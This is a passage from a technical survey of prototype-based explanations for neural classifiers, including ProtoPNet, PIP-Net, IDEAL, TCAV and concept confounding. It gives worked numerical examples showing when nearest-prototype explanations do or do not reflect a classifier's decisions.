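Wang and colleagues express the resulting decisions as rules. For example, an image is classified as a goose if it is more similar to one of the four goose photographs than to every representative photograph of any other class. With 1,000 classes and four photographs each, that means 3,996 comparisons for each goose photograph. The full rule is too long to read in practice, but a few of the comparisons can still be informative. For a photograph of a kuvasz, a large white dog, DNC gave 50.7% to a white wolf photograph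 and 48.1% to a kuvasz photograph, so a user can see both the mistake and how narrow the decision was.

The comparison with linear heads again covers only accuracy, not how often the two networks predict the same class. DNC's encoder also differs from the ordinary network's, so even if their predictions always agreed, DNC's distances would describe embeddings that the ordinary network never computes. DNC is therefore best understood as an alternative to a network with a linear head, rather than as an explanation of one.

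### Prototypes on a pretrained encoder

Training a large network from scratch takes a lot of computation, so many users start with an encoder already trained on a large, general collection of images. They then usually fine-tune it, meaning they continue training it on their own data. In *Towards interpretable-by-design deep learning algorithms*, Angelov, Kangin and Zhang (2023) propose leaving the encoder unchanged and only choosing prototypes from the new data. Their framework, IDEAL, gives each image the class of its nearest prototype by Euclidean distance.

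The table shows the accuracy of IDEAL with a vision transformer as the encoder.

| Classifier | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original encoder, random training images as prototypes | 93.23% | 72.39% |
| Original encoder, k-means centres | 95.59% | 79.12% |
| Fine-tuned encoder, random training images as prototypes | 98.56% | 89.9% |
| Fine-tuned encoder, k-means centres | 98.53% | 90.48% |
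| Fine-tuned network with its own head | 98.51% | 90.29% |

Without fine-tuning, the nearest-centre rule was 2.9 points behind the fine-tuned network on CIFAR-10 and 11.2 points behind on CIFAR-100. But preparing the CIFAR-10 classifier took about 15 minutes instead of more than four hours. New classes are also easy to add, since they only need their own prototypes.

After fine-tuning, random prototypes did about as well as k-means centres. Angelov and colleagues attribute this to fine-tuning, which separates the classes so clearly that almost any example can represent its class. The distances still reflect how the classifier decides, whichever prototypes it uses. But another random draw would produce different comparison images with nearly the same accuracy, so good accuracy is not evidence that the images shown represent their class better than others would.

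Using real images as prototypes can lower accuracy more than it does in DNC. On CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning, replacing each k-means centre with the nearest training image lowered accuracy from 95.59% to 94.04%. Letting the nine nearest of these images vote raised it to 95.34%, but the explanation then has to include nine images rather than one. *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (2026), which applies the IDEAL approach to images of the digestive tract, keeps several prototypes per class because a single centre poorly summarizes a class that contains many different abnormalities.

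Angelov and colleagues also tested the effect of a misleading clue in the training data. They used five bird species and added a coloured shape to every training image of three of them, so a network could learn to recognize the shape instead of the bird. The table gives F1 scores, which combine how many birds of a species a classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that species.

| Classifier with a vision transformer encoder | Trained on ordinary images | Trained on marked images |
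|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned network with its own head | 93.9 | 69.1 |
| Fine-tuned encoder, k-means centres | 92.9 | 66.6 |
| Original encoder, k-means centres | 90.7 | 80.7 |

Replacing the head of the fine-tuned network did not help, because the centres came from the same embeddings. Keeping the original encoder helped much more, though not in every network. When VGG-16, an older convolutional encoder, used real images as prototypes, the fine-tuned version scored 71.0 and the original 64.1.

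One example from this test shows why the nearest image is not enough to explain a decision. IDEAL correctly classified a photograph of a black-footed albatross because the nearest prototype, at a distance of 39.120, was of the same species. The next nearest, at 39.138, was a sooty albatross. A user who saw only the nearest prototype would not know that a difference of 0.018 had decided the class.

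As with KMEx and DNC, these results compare accuracy or F1 scores, not individual decisions. IDEAL also makes only the comparison with prototypes transparent, and Angelov and colleagues say they do not try to explain the embedding space itself.

### Robustness in embedding space and in the image

A nearest-prototype rule allows us to calculate how far an embedding can move before its class might change. Let d₁ be its distance to the nearest prototype of the predicted class and d₂ its distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. Moving the embedding by a distance t can increase d₁ by at most t and reduce d₂ by at most t. The class therefore cannot change as long as t is smaller than

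ε = (d₂ − d₁)/2.

For example, if the plain (not squared) distances d₁ and d₂ are 3 and 5, any movement shorter than 1 cannot change the predicted class. Linear heads allow a similar guarantee, since the distance to the boundary with a rival class is the logit gap divided by the length of the difference between the two weight vectors.

Neither guarantee by itself applies to the photograph, because the encoder may turn a tiny change in the pixels into a large change in the embedding. Someone could then alter a gull photograph invisibly and move its embedding next to a tern prototype. The explanation for the classifier's new answer would be a small distance to terns, although the photograph would still look like a gull.

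To rule this out, we need a limit on how much the encoder can stretch distances. An encoder has *Lipschitz constant* L if the distance between two embeddings is never more than L times the distance between their inputs. Khan and colleagues prove that changes to the input smaller than ε/L then cannot change the class. With ε = 1 and L = 100, any change smaller than 0.01 is safe. Shrinking the embeddings doesn't increase the safe change to the input, because dividing them all by 10 divides both L and ε by 10.

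Computing L exactly is impractical for deep networks, so Khan and colleagues encourage a small L during training. They add random noise to each training image and penalize the encoder if the embedding moves more than 0.032 times as far as the image. They then freeze the encoder and fit the prototypes. The table shows accuracy on unaltered images. Imagenette consists of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes.

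| Dataset | Linear head, ordinary encoder | Linear head, constrained encoder | Prototypes, ordinary encoder | Prototypes, constrained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.2% | 98.4% | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.0% | 76.3% | 79.2% | 76.5% |
| Imagenette | 73.2% | 65.2% | 76.4% | 67.2% |

The constraint did not lower accuracy on MNIST, but it lowered accuracy by 2.7 points on CIFAR-10 and by 8 to 9 points on Imagenette. Khan and colleagues attribute the drop on Imagenette to slower learning, since all the encoders trained for 50 epochs.

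Even so, the encoders violated the constraint for 25% of the sampled pairs of images on MNIST, 55% on Imagenette and 95% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the average stretch was 0.081, about 2.5 times the target. A penalty ten times as strong reduced the violations to 40% on CIFAR-10 and 13% on Imagenette, but accuracy fell to 67% and 31%, respectively. Sampling random pairs also can't rule out a greater stretch in an untested direction. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for these networks, and their robustness has to be measured by attacking them.

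The benefit was clearest on MNIST. Khan and colleagues used an attack that repeatedly adjusts all the pixels to worsen the classification, changing each by at most 20% of the brightness range. The constrained encoder with prototypes still classified about 53% of the digits correctly, while accuracy fell to nearly zero for every classifier with an ordinary encoder. On CIFAR-10, they used a second attack to search for the smallest change that alters the predicted class. For the prototype head, that change was the same size with and without the constraint.

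The second attack also gives indirect evidence that heads with similar accuracy can have different decision boundaries. With the ordinary MNIST encoder, the linear and prototype heads differed in accuracy by only 0.4 points, but the attack needed an average change of 0.91 to defeat the linear head and 1.57 to defeat the prototype head. Part of this difference could come from the attack, which may work better on some heads than on others. If the rest comes from the boundaries, the prototype head's margins would be a misleading measure of how easily the linear head's decisions change.

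## Networks that compare image parts with prototypes

Comparing whole-image embeddings can show that a photograph resembles another photograph of a woodpecker, but not which features the two birds share. Networks with part prototypes compare smaller pieces of the image, so they can match the head of one bird with the head of another. ProtoPNet, the best-known of these networks, uses distances to its prototypes in every decision. It weights the results, so the closest prototype may not have the most influence on the decision.

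### How ProtoPNet scores a class

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built ProtoPNet on an ordinary convolutional encoder but left out the final averaging step. For a photograph of a bird, the encoder produces a 7 × 7 grid of vectors, one for each patch of the image. The network also stores ten part prototypes per class, or 2,000 for 200 bird species. Each prototype is as long as a patch vector. The network scores the classes in four steps:

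1. It computes the squared distance d² between each prototype and each of the 49 patch vectors.
2. It turns each squared distance into a similarity, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small positive number.
3. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest similarity, which belongs to the closest patch. This number is the prototype's *activation*.
4. A linear layer without biases multiplies the 2,000 activations by its weights and adds up the results to give one logit per class.

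In one example, the network compared a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker with the prototypes of that species. The bird's head had a similarity score of 6.499 with a head prototype, and its wing had a score of 4.392 with a wing prototype. The network multiplied these scores and those of the other prototypes by their weights and added the results to get the logit.

The similarity function magnifies differences between small distances. With ε = 0.0001, for example, it gives these values:

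| Squared distance | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.10 | 0.69 | 2.40 | 4.61 | 6.81 | 9.21 |

In ProtoPNet, one very close match can outweigh several fairly close ones. Suppose gull and tern have two prototypes each, and each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the other. If the squared distances are 0.001 and 1 for gull and 0.1 and 0.1 for tern, gull has the higher logit, 7.5 against 4.8, although its prototypes are further away in total. So even when all its prototypes count equally, ProtoPNet lacks the fixed relationship between distance differences and logit gaps that holds for a linear head with exact prototypes.

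Chen and colleagues contrast ProtoPNet with methods that explain a classifier after training, writing that its explanations are "actually used during classification". This is true of the complete list of activations and weights, which reproduces every logit exactly. But that list has 2,000 entries for each photograph, too many to read, so a practical explanation has to omit most of them. Whether the shorter explanation still accounts for the decision depends on which entries remain.

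The design had a modest effect on accuracy. Across six encoders, ProtoPNet's accuracy on cropped bird photographs ranged from 3.5 points below to 2.9 points above that of an ordinary network. Adding the logits of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8% but increased the number of prototypes.

### Training and projection

Training has three stages. In the first, Chen and colleagues train the encoder and the prototypes while keeping the weights of the linear layer fixed. These weights are 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between a prototype and every other class. The loss is cross-entropy plus two terms. The *cluster cost* pulls at least one patch of each training image towards a prototype of the correct class, and the *separation cost* pushes all of the image's patches away from the prototypes of other classes.

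The second stage, *projection*, replaces each prototype with the closest patch vector from the training images of its class. The network then compares new images with real patches, so unlike in KMEx, the vector it uses comes directly from the training example that the user sees.

Projection can change predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays the same if the prototypes move only slightly and the winning class leads by at least

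2m · log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)),

where m is the number of prototypes per class and δ, a number between 0 and 1, helps set how far the prototypes may move. The product inside the logarithm is always greater than 2, so with ten prototypes per class the lead must exceed 13.8. That is more than twice the similarity score of the woodpecker's head. The theorem therefore protects only very clear decisions, and it also assumes that prototypes have no effect on the logits of other classes.

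In the third stage, Chen and colleagues train only the linear layer. A penalty pushes the weights between prototypes and other classes towards zero, to discourage the network from recognizing one species mainly by how little it resembles another. The penalty does not apply to the weights between prototypes and their own class, so these can move away from 1 and become unequal.

### When a less similar prototype counts for more

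A prototype contributes its activation times its weight to a logit. Saralajew and colleagues treat ProtoPNet and similar networks as having RBF heads. They point out that a less similar prototype can contribute more than the most similar one if the weights are unconstrained.

Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues designed PIP-Net to give shorter explanations than ProtoPNet. Each prototype in PIP-Net is one entry of the patch vectors rather than a separate vector. The network applies softmax to each patch vector so that its entries sum to 1, and we can read each entry as the probability that the patch shows a particular prototype. A prototype's presence score is its highest value across all patches. A class score is the sum of these presence scores, each multiplied by a non-negative weight.

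Nauta and colleagues first train the prototypes without class labels. They make two altered versions of each training image, using changes that a person would consider unimportant, and train the network to assign matching patches to the same prototype. A second loss term prevents the network from using one prototype for every patch. When they train the whole network to classify, most weights in the last layer become zero. On CUB-200, the network reached 84.3% accuracy with the better of two encoders. An average image contained about ten prototypes that mattered to at least one class, of which four mattered to the predicted class.

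Nauta and colleagues argue that this simple last layer prevents unfaithful explanations by relating the prototypes directly to the classification. But the weights can differ considerably between classes. In a PIP-Net trained on CUB-200, Saralajew and colleagues found an average weight of 14.1 for blue jay and 8.7 for green jay. At these weights, a blue jay prototype with a presence score of 0.4 adds 5.6 to its class score, while a green jay prototype with a presence score of 0.6 adds only 5.2.

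In another case, PIP-Net classified a fish crow as a common raven. The most similar prototype, a feather pattern, correctly indicated a fish crow, but a less similar prototype, a hooked beak, had a larger weight and led the network to choose raven. Someone who saw only the similarities would expect it to choose fish crow. A score sheet that included the weights would explain the mistake correctly, so this objection applies only to explanations that leave them out.

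Saralajew and colleagues propose a different last layer, Classification-by-Components (CBC), whose weights are probabilities. A component is a prototype that does not belong to a particular class. If d_k is the similarity of component k to the image, on a scale from 0 to 1, the score of class c is

p_c = Σ_k [a_ck · d_k + b_ck · (1 − d_k)].

The weight a_ck sets how much the presence of the component adds to the class score, and b_ck sets how much its absence adds. All the weights for a class are non-negative and sum to 1, so every class score also lies between 0 and 1. For example, a vermilion flycatcher has a pointed beak, while a cardinal has a broad one. Suppose the flycatcher class gives a weight of 0.7 to the presence of a pointed beak and 0.3 to the absence of a broad one. If the similarities are 0.9 and 0.2, the score is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.87.

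Evidence from absence was essential to CBC's accuracy. CBC reached 87.8% on CUB-200 with PIP-Net's better encoder, but a version that could use only the presence of components reached 28.6%. The constraint on the weights can lower accuracy. Classifiers that compared raw MNIST digits with prototypes, without an encoder, reached 92.2% with unconstrained weights, 87.4% with CBC, and 77.3% with constrained weights but no evidence from absence.

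CBC makes the scores of different classes comparable, but the most similar component doesn't always contribute the most. A component with a similarity of 0.9 and a weight of 0.2 adds 0.18, less than the 0.30 added by one with a similarity of 0.6 and a weight of 0.5. Saralajew and colleagues describe their deep network as only partially interpretable, because it is hard to follow how the encoder determines the similarities.

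### Prototype language models

Text classifiers can have the same problem. In prototype language models, a language model such as BERT turns a text into a vector, and the classifier compares this vector with learned prototypes. Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues examined three such designs in *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models* (2025) and found two ways in which the explanations differ from what the models compute.

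The first error concerns which prototypes the user sees. Two of the three designs, proto-lm and ProtoTex, multiply similarities by the weights of a linear layer, so the closest prototypes are not necessarily the most influential, but their explanations present them that way. ProtoPatient avoids this error because it classifies directly from the similarities.

A learned prototype is a vector with no text of its own, so the explanation shows the user the training text whose vector is closest to it. The model does not use that text's vector in its computation. Koulogeorge and colleagues measured the distance between each prototype and the vector of its closest training text in proto-lm and ProtoTex, and found that it was above zero in every case.

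The proposed remedy, Faithful Alignment, ranks prototypes by weight times similarity, requires all weights to be positive, and replaces each prototype with the vector of the nearest training text, as ProtoPNet's projection does with image patches. Average accuracy rose by 0.72 points for proto-lm and 0.64 for ProtoPatient, but fell by 2.94 for ProtoTex.

Some of the losses were large, although Koulogeorge and colleagues call them minor. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, ProtoTex with BERT fell from 66.7% to 53.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Requiring positive weights may be one reason, since image classifiers also did much worse when they could not use evidence against a class.

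Even when all weights are positive, a prototype that contributes a lot to the winning class's score can also have made that class less likely to win. If it adds 5 to the winning class's score and 7 to the runner-up's, it reduces the winner's lead, but a ranking by weight times similarity would still count it as support for the winner.

### Explanations that guarantee the class

In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) examine what happens when an explanation lists only the prototypes with the highest activations. They imagine a network that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins with five part prototypes. The last column below is each prototype's activation in the first image multiplied by the difference between its two weights.

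| Part prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Activation, first image | Activation, second image | Effect on royal's lead, first image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 | −10 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 | −30 |
| Black back and white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 | +80 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 | +30 |

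The first image scores 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network classifies it as a royal penguin. An explanation that shows only the top prototype reads "royal beak, 8". The second image has the same top prototype with the same activation, but it scores 137 for emperor and 115 for royal. The explanation is therefore the same for two images that the network classifies differently.

The last column adds up to royal's lead of 68 points. It shows that the crests mattered as much as the emperor's neck patch despite their lower activation, and that the black back and white belly slightly favoured emperor. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) uses a similar calculation in a vision transformer that compares parts of an object, and pairs of parts, with prototypes. For each part or pair, it subtracts the average contribution to the next three classes from the contribution to the predicted class. These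 differences add up to the predicted class's lead over the average of those three. *Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* (2026) instead uses non-negative weights and no biases, so each logit is an exact sum of supporting evidence. A user still has to compare the sums for both sexes to see what decided between them.

Soria and colleagues ask how much an explanation must contain to guarantee the class. In formal logic, an *abductive explanation* of a classifier's answer is a condition that the input satisfies, such that every input satisfying it gets the same class. Earlier work usually stated such conditions in terms of pixels, whereas an *abductive latent explanation* states them in terms of the encoder's output, for example through prototype activations. It is *subset-minimal* if removing any part would destroy the guarantee.

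A list of the k highest prototype activations gives those values and shows that no other activation exceeds the lowest of them. To test whether this information guarantees the prediction, Soria and colleagues take each rival class in turn and choose the unlisted activations, within this limit, that favour it most. If the predicted class still scores highest every time, the list is sufficient. Otherwise, they add the next prototype and repeat the test.

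For the first penguin image, "royal beak, 8" allows every other activation to range from 0 to 8. In the worst case for royal, the first three prototypes have an activation of 8 and the crests have 0, so emperor wins by 216 to 120. Adding "emperor's yellow neck patch, 3" limits the remaining activations to at most 3. The worst case is now 95 for royal and 81 for emperor, so two prototypes are sufficient. The second prototype is evidence for emperor, the losing class, but it is needed for the guarantee because its low activation shows how weak that evidence is.

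Soria and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on each of seven datasets and measured how many prototypes such a list needs on average.

| Dataset | All images | Correctly classified | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8.8 | 8.8 | – |
| Stanford Cars | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Oxford Pets | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| CUB-200 | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Oxford Flowers | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
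| CIFAR-100 | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

A typical explanation shows ten prototypes, but the average number required is below ten only on MNIST. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all ProtoPNet explanations of this kind are misleading for the networks they tested. The averages alone don't establish this, because a few very long lists can raise an average. On Stanford Cars, correctly classified images needed only 12.3 prototypes on average, so ten may have been enough for many of them. On CUB-200, ten seems much less likely to have been enough for most images.

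The test is also stricter than real images require. Its worst cases can combine activations that no photograph would produce, such as a perfect match with the beaks of several species at once. The figures are therefore the number of prototypes this method needs for a proof, and a shorter list might be enough for every image the network could receive.

Distances can rule out some of these impossible combinations. If a patch is at distance 1 from the royal beak prototype, and that prototype is at distance 5 from the emperor beak prototype, then by the triangle inequality the patch must be between 4 and 6 from the emperor beak prototype. Knowing the patch's distances to other prototypes can narrow this range further.

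On CIFAR-10, where the encoder's grid has only one patch, this method needed an average of 8.7 distances instead of 41.4 activations. On CUB-200, it has to consider every patch-prototype pair. Correct predictions there needed an average of 671 pairs, while incorrect ones needed all 98,000. Soria and colleagues suggest that the length of the proof could measure uncertainty, but they accept that explanations with thousands of entries are too long for people to use.

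### Other similarity measures

In a follow-up, Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L2*, extend these guarantees to networks that don't use plain Euclidean distance. The method that lists the highest activations works for any similarity measure, but the geometric limits have to be worked out separately for each:

- TesNet uses cosine similarity. The angle between vectors obeys the triangle inequality, although one minus the cosine does not. If a patch is 20 degrees from one prototype, which is 90 degrees from another, the patch is between 70 and 110 degrees from the second.
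- In PIP-Net, the entries of a patch vector sum to 1. If one prototype accounts for 0.9 of a patch, no other can account for more than 0.1 of it.
- In a Gaussian version of ProtoPNet, each prototype has its own spread, so the same distance can mean a high similarity to one prototype and a low similarity to another. Soria and colleagues convert the similarities back into Euclidean distances before they calculate the limits.
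- ProtoPool subtracts a prototype's average similarity across the image from its highest similarity. A prototype that matches the whole background therefore gets a low activation, even if one patch is very close to it.

The table shows how many of the highest activations guaranteed the class on CUB-200.

| Network | Accuracy | Average number of prototypes needed |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 314 |
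| Gaussian ProtoPNet | 81.4% | 95 |
| ProtoPool | 82.5% | 67 |
| TesNet | 86.8% | 58 |
| PIP-Net | 82.7% | 18 |

ProtoPNet needed 314 prototypes here and 239 in the earlier experiment, so the number also depends on how the network was trained. Soria and colleagues attribute PIP-Net's short explanations to its last layer, in which most weights are zero and none are negative. This is plausible, because a prototype with no weight for either of two classes cannot affect the choice between them. But the networks differ in other ways, such as their total number of prototypes, which is about 220 for ProtoPool and 2,000 for ProtoPNet.

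TesNet had shorter explanations than PIP-Net on Oxford Pets, where it needed about 16 prototypes (4.4% of its total) and the best method for PIP-Net needed 30. Even on CUB-200, PIP-Net's average of 18 had a standard deviation of 38, so some birds needed far more prototypes.

### Splitting a trained head into parts

All these networks need special training. Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks*, instead add part prototypes to an ordinary classifier after training, without changing its predictions. They split the weight vector w of each class into a few part prototypes that add up to it:

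w = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_n.

The dot product of w with any embedding is then the sum of the dot products with the parts. Because the embedding averages over image regions, each contribution can also be traced to particular regions. ProtoPNet, by contrast, keeps only the closest patch for each prototype, so its heatmaps can highlight regions that had no effect on the score.

To find the parts, Tan and colleagues apply non-negative matrix factorization to the patch vectors of a class. This method approximates each patch vector as a weighted sum of a few shared vectors, with no negative weights. For birds, the shared vectors tend to respond to the head, wing or belly. Tan and colleagues then scale these vectors so that their sum is as close as possible to w. The sum still doesn't equal w, so they divide the remainder among the vectors while trying not to change which regions each one responds to.

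The remainder strongly affects accuracy. With three prototypes per class, a ResNet34 reached 16.4% accuracy on ImageNet before this last step and 75.1% after it. With ten prototypes per class, accuracy before the step was 28.4%. The vectors that the factorization found may therefore represent recognizable parts, but they contain too little of the information the classifier uses to tell classes apart.

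The refined prototypes still tend to respond to consistent places. In a ResNet34 trained on CUB-200, 62.3% of them responded to the same body part across different photographs, compared with 15.1% of ProtoPNet's prototypes. But these percentages measure only where a prototype responds, and the remainder may have changed what it responds to there.

An exact sum also doesn't determine a unique explanation. For example, a class with weight vector (4, 2) gives the embedding (1, 2) a logit of 8. Splitting the weight vector into (3, 0) and (1, 2) gives contributions of 3 and 5, while splitting it into (2, 2) and (2, 0) gives 6 and 2. Both splits reproduce the logit for every embedding, so choosing between them requires another criterion. Tan and colleagues prefer parts that people can recognize.

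*EPIC*, by Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, uses a similar freedom to change the encoder's coordinates. It multiplies every patch vector by an invertible matrix U and the head's weights by its inverse, U⁻¹. The two changes cancel, so the logits stay the same. On ImageNet, a ResNet50 had 80.8% accuracy before and after the change, while an older method that replaced the head reached 67.8%.

Each entry of the transformed vectors serves as a prototype, and the user sees the five training images in which that entry is largest. Borycki and colleagues choose U to make these entries as *pure* as possible. They measure purity by finding the patch where an entry is largest and dividing the entry by the length of that patch's vector. A value of 1 means that all the other entries in that patch are zero, so the patch illustrates only one prototype.

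This change of coordinates alters the distances between embeddings unless U is orthogonal, which means it only rotates or reflects the space. Borycki and colleagues allow both orthogonal and non-orthogonal matrices, so their method can explain a linear head exactly without giving distance any particular meaning.

As with ProtoPNet, the explanation is exact only if it lists every contribution. EPIC shows the few that add most to the predicted class's score and omits those that lower it. In a user study, participants saw such explanations for the network's two highest-scoring classes and had to identify which class the network had predicted. They were right 57% of the time on ImageNet and 55% on CUB-200, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

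## From class prototypes to attribute prototypes

An *attribute prototype* is built for an attribute named in advance, such as "striped wing", whereas the part prototypes of a network such as ProtoPNet have no names until someone looks at the image patches that match them. The simplest way to make an attribute prototype is to average the embeddings of all the training photographs of birds with striped wings. The alternative is to learn the vector by adjusting it until its match with an image predicts whether the bird has the attribute.

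Nearness to an attribute prototype seems to tell us more than nearness to a class prototype. Saying that a photograph lies near the woodpecker mean adds little to the network's answer, "woodpecker". Saying that it lies near the striped-wing prototype sounds like a reason for that answer, and a birdwatcher could check it against the photograph. According to premise 4, nearness to the attribute prototype is a reason, because the argument about class prototypes also applies to attributes.

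But the equivalence between linear heads and class prototypes depends on the head's weight vectors, and a head trained on classes has one for each class and none for attributes such as stripes. We can compute an attribute's mean embedding whether or not the attribute affects any decision. For example, we could average the embeddings of all photographs taken on a Tuesday and measure any new photograph's distance from that prototype.

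### How an attribute direction changes the logits

A weaker claim does carry over to attributes. Suppose an attribute shifts embeddings in the direction a, a vector of length 1. The logit gap between classes k and j is

(w_k − w_j)·z + b_k − b_j.

Moving the embedding a distance t along a replaces z with z + ta, which changes the gap by

t(w_k − w_j)·a.

The attribute therefore favours class k over class j if the dot product (w_k − w_j)·a is positive, and it has no effect on the choice between them if the dot product is zero.

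For example, suppose woodpecker has the weight vector (2, 0) and sparrow has (0, 2), with no biases. The difference is (2, −2), so a photograph with embedding (1, 0) gives woodpecker a lead of 2. The table shows what happens if we move this embedding all the way to one of two attribute prototypes.

| Attribute prototype | Direction a | Distance moved | Woodpecker's lead before | Woodpecker's lead after |
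|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | (1, 0) | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| (4, 3) | (1, 1)/√2 | 4.2 | 2 | 2 |

Each unit along (1, 0) adds 2 to the lead. Moving along (1, 1)/√2 does not change the lead, although it reduces the distance to the attribute prototype from 4.2 to zero. A small distance to this prototype would correctly indicate that the photograph has the attribute, but the attribute would not have affected the choice.

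Adding a second prototype for birds without the attribute does not solve the problem. The difference between the squared distances to the "striped" and "not striped" means is linear in z, like a logit gap. But the classifier it corresponds to separates striped birds from plain ones, whereas we want to explain a head that predicts species.

The product (w_k − w_j)·a is the same for every photograph, so it describes the head. To explain a single decision, we also need t, the distance along a between the photograph's embedding and that of a comparable bird without the attribute. Even all 312 attributes may not account for the whole gap, because their directions span at most 312 of the embedding's 512 dimensions, and the weight difference between two species will usually have a component outside that span.

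### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a widely used test of this kind, called TCAV. They call an attribute a concept and represent it by a direction rather than a point. To test whether stripes matter to a network's zebra class, they proceed as follows:

1. Collect images of striped things and a set of random images.
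2. Pass both sets through the network up to a chosen layer and train a linear classifier to separate them. Its weight vector is the *concept activation vector* for "striped".
3. For each zebra image, calculate whether the zebra logit rises or falls as the layer's output moves slightly along this vector.
4. Report the share of zebra images for which it rises.

Even a meaningless set of images produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with different random images, typically 500 times, and discard concepts whose scores do not differ significantly from 0.5.

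Kim et al. tested TCAV on networks whose training photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers had captions written on them. Depending on how often the captions were right, a network could learn to rely on the picture, the caption or both. Each network's accuracy on photographs without captions showed which it relied on, and the TCAV scores closely matched these results. Fifty people who judged from heatmaps whether the picture or the caption mattered more were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

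TCAV is less informative in the embedding that feeds a linear head. There the logit of class k changes at the rate w_k·v along a concept vector v for every input, so the score can only be 0 or 1. The score can also mislead, because it is computed from one logit at a time. In the example above, moving along (1, 1)/√2 raises the woodpecker and sparrow logits equally, so the attribute would score 1 for both species even though it does not change the decision between them. Using the logit gap instead of the logit avoids this error.

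In earlier layers the scores can vary between inputs, but scores from different layers can also contradict each other. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) tested the concept "striped" in several layers of a ResNet-50. A linear classifier recognized stripes with more than 96% accuracy in each layer. Yet the scores in a late layer suggested that stripes favour the classes tiger and leopard, while those in earlier layers suggested no effect. Being able to read an attribute from a layer is therefore poor evidence that the network uses it.

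### Confounding

So far, we have assumed that we know the direction in which an attribute shifts the embedding. If the attribute occurs mostly in one class, the average embedding of its examples also encodes that class.

Suppose a training set has as many woodpeckers as sparrows, and 90% of the woodpeckers but 10% of the sparrows have striped wings. Plain woodpeckers have the embedding (5, 0) and plain sparrows (0, 5), and stripes add (1, 1) to either embedding. With the same head as before, stripes have no effect on the decision. The table shows what we would conclude from different comparisons of means.

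| Birds compared | Mean with stripes | Mean without stripes | Difference | Apparent effect on woodpecker's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | (5.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 4.5) | (5, −3) | +16 |
| Woodpeckers only | (6, 1) | (5, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| Sparrows only | (1, 6) | (0, 5) | (1, 1) | 0 |

When we compare all birds, stripes appear to have an effect that is actually due to species. Distances are misleading in the same way. A plain woodpecker's squared distance to the "striped wing" prototype (5.5, 1.5) is 2.5, while a striped sparrow's is 40.5, so the prototype mostly detects woodpeckers.

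Nicolson and colleagues produced this error in a network trained to recognize striped triangles in generated images of coloured, textured shapes. When every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally common, only "striped" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers. They then changed the dataset so that only triangles were red. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" became more similar, and "red" also got a high score.

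They consider it unlikely that the network used redness, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles. This shows that the network did not need redness, but redness could still have affected its output. Since every red shape in this dataset was a triangle, a network could treat red as extra evidence without making mistakes. Recolouring the triangles and comparing the logits would test this more directly.

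One remedy is to compare the attribute means within a class, as in the last two rows of the table. This requires examples with and without the attribute in the same class, so it fails for zebras, all of which have stripes. The attribute can also still be confounded with other attributes. For example, the striped woodpeckers might all be adults.

*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) addresses the overlap between attributes. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, beards and neckties often occur together, so their vectors point in similar directions. Moving along the necktie vector to add a necktie to a portrait can then also add a moustache. Erogullari and colleagues fit all the vectors together and penalize any pair that is not perpendicular. They tested this on portraits and on computer-generated birds whose beak type determined the tail type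 70% of the time. In both cases, the vectors became almost perpendicular and still separated images with and without each attribute nearly as well as before.

Perpendicular vectors are useful for changing one attribute at a time, but they need not be the true attribute directions. If beards and neckties shift the embedding in similar directions, forcing their vectors to be perpendicular makes at least one of them wrong. Erogullari and colleagues note that too large a penalty would probably produce random perpendicular directions. Whether two vectors are perpendicular also depends on the encoder's coordinates, which can change without affecting any logit.

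The other remedy is to intervene, on either the embedding or the photograph. With a linear head, moving the embedding along the attribute direction and recalculating the logits only repeats the formula above. If the direction is (5, −3), the intervention makes the bird more like a woodpecker as well as more striped. Editing the photograph is more informative. If we paint stripes on a sparrow's wing and embed both versions, the difference between the embeddings shows how stripes change that photograph's embedding, and comparing the logits shows whether the stripes matter to the classifier. This works only if the edit changes nothing else that the encoder responds to.

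### Detectors and patterns

A vector can represent an attribute in two ways. A *detector* specifies how to combine the entries of an embedding to determine whether the attribute is present. A *pattern* describes how the embedding changes when the attribute appears. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains the difference for brain recordings, where confusing the two could lead a surgeon to cut in the wrong place.

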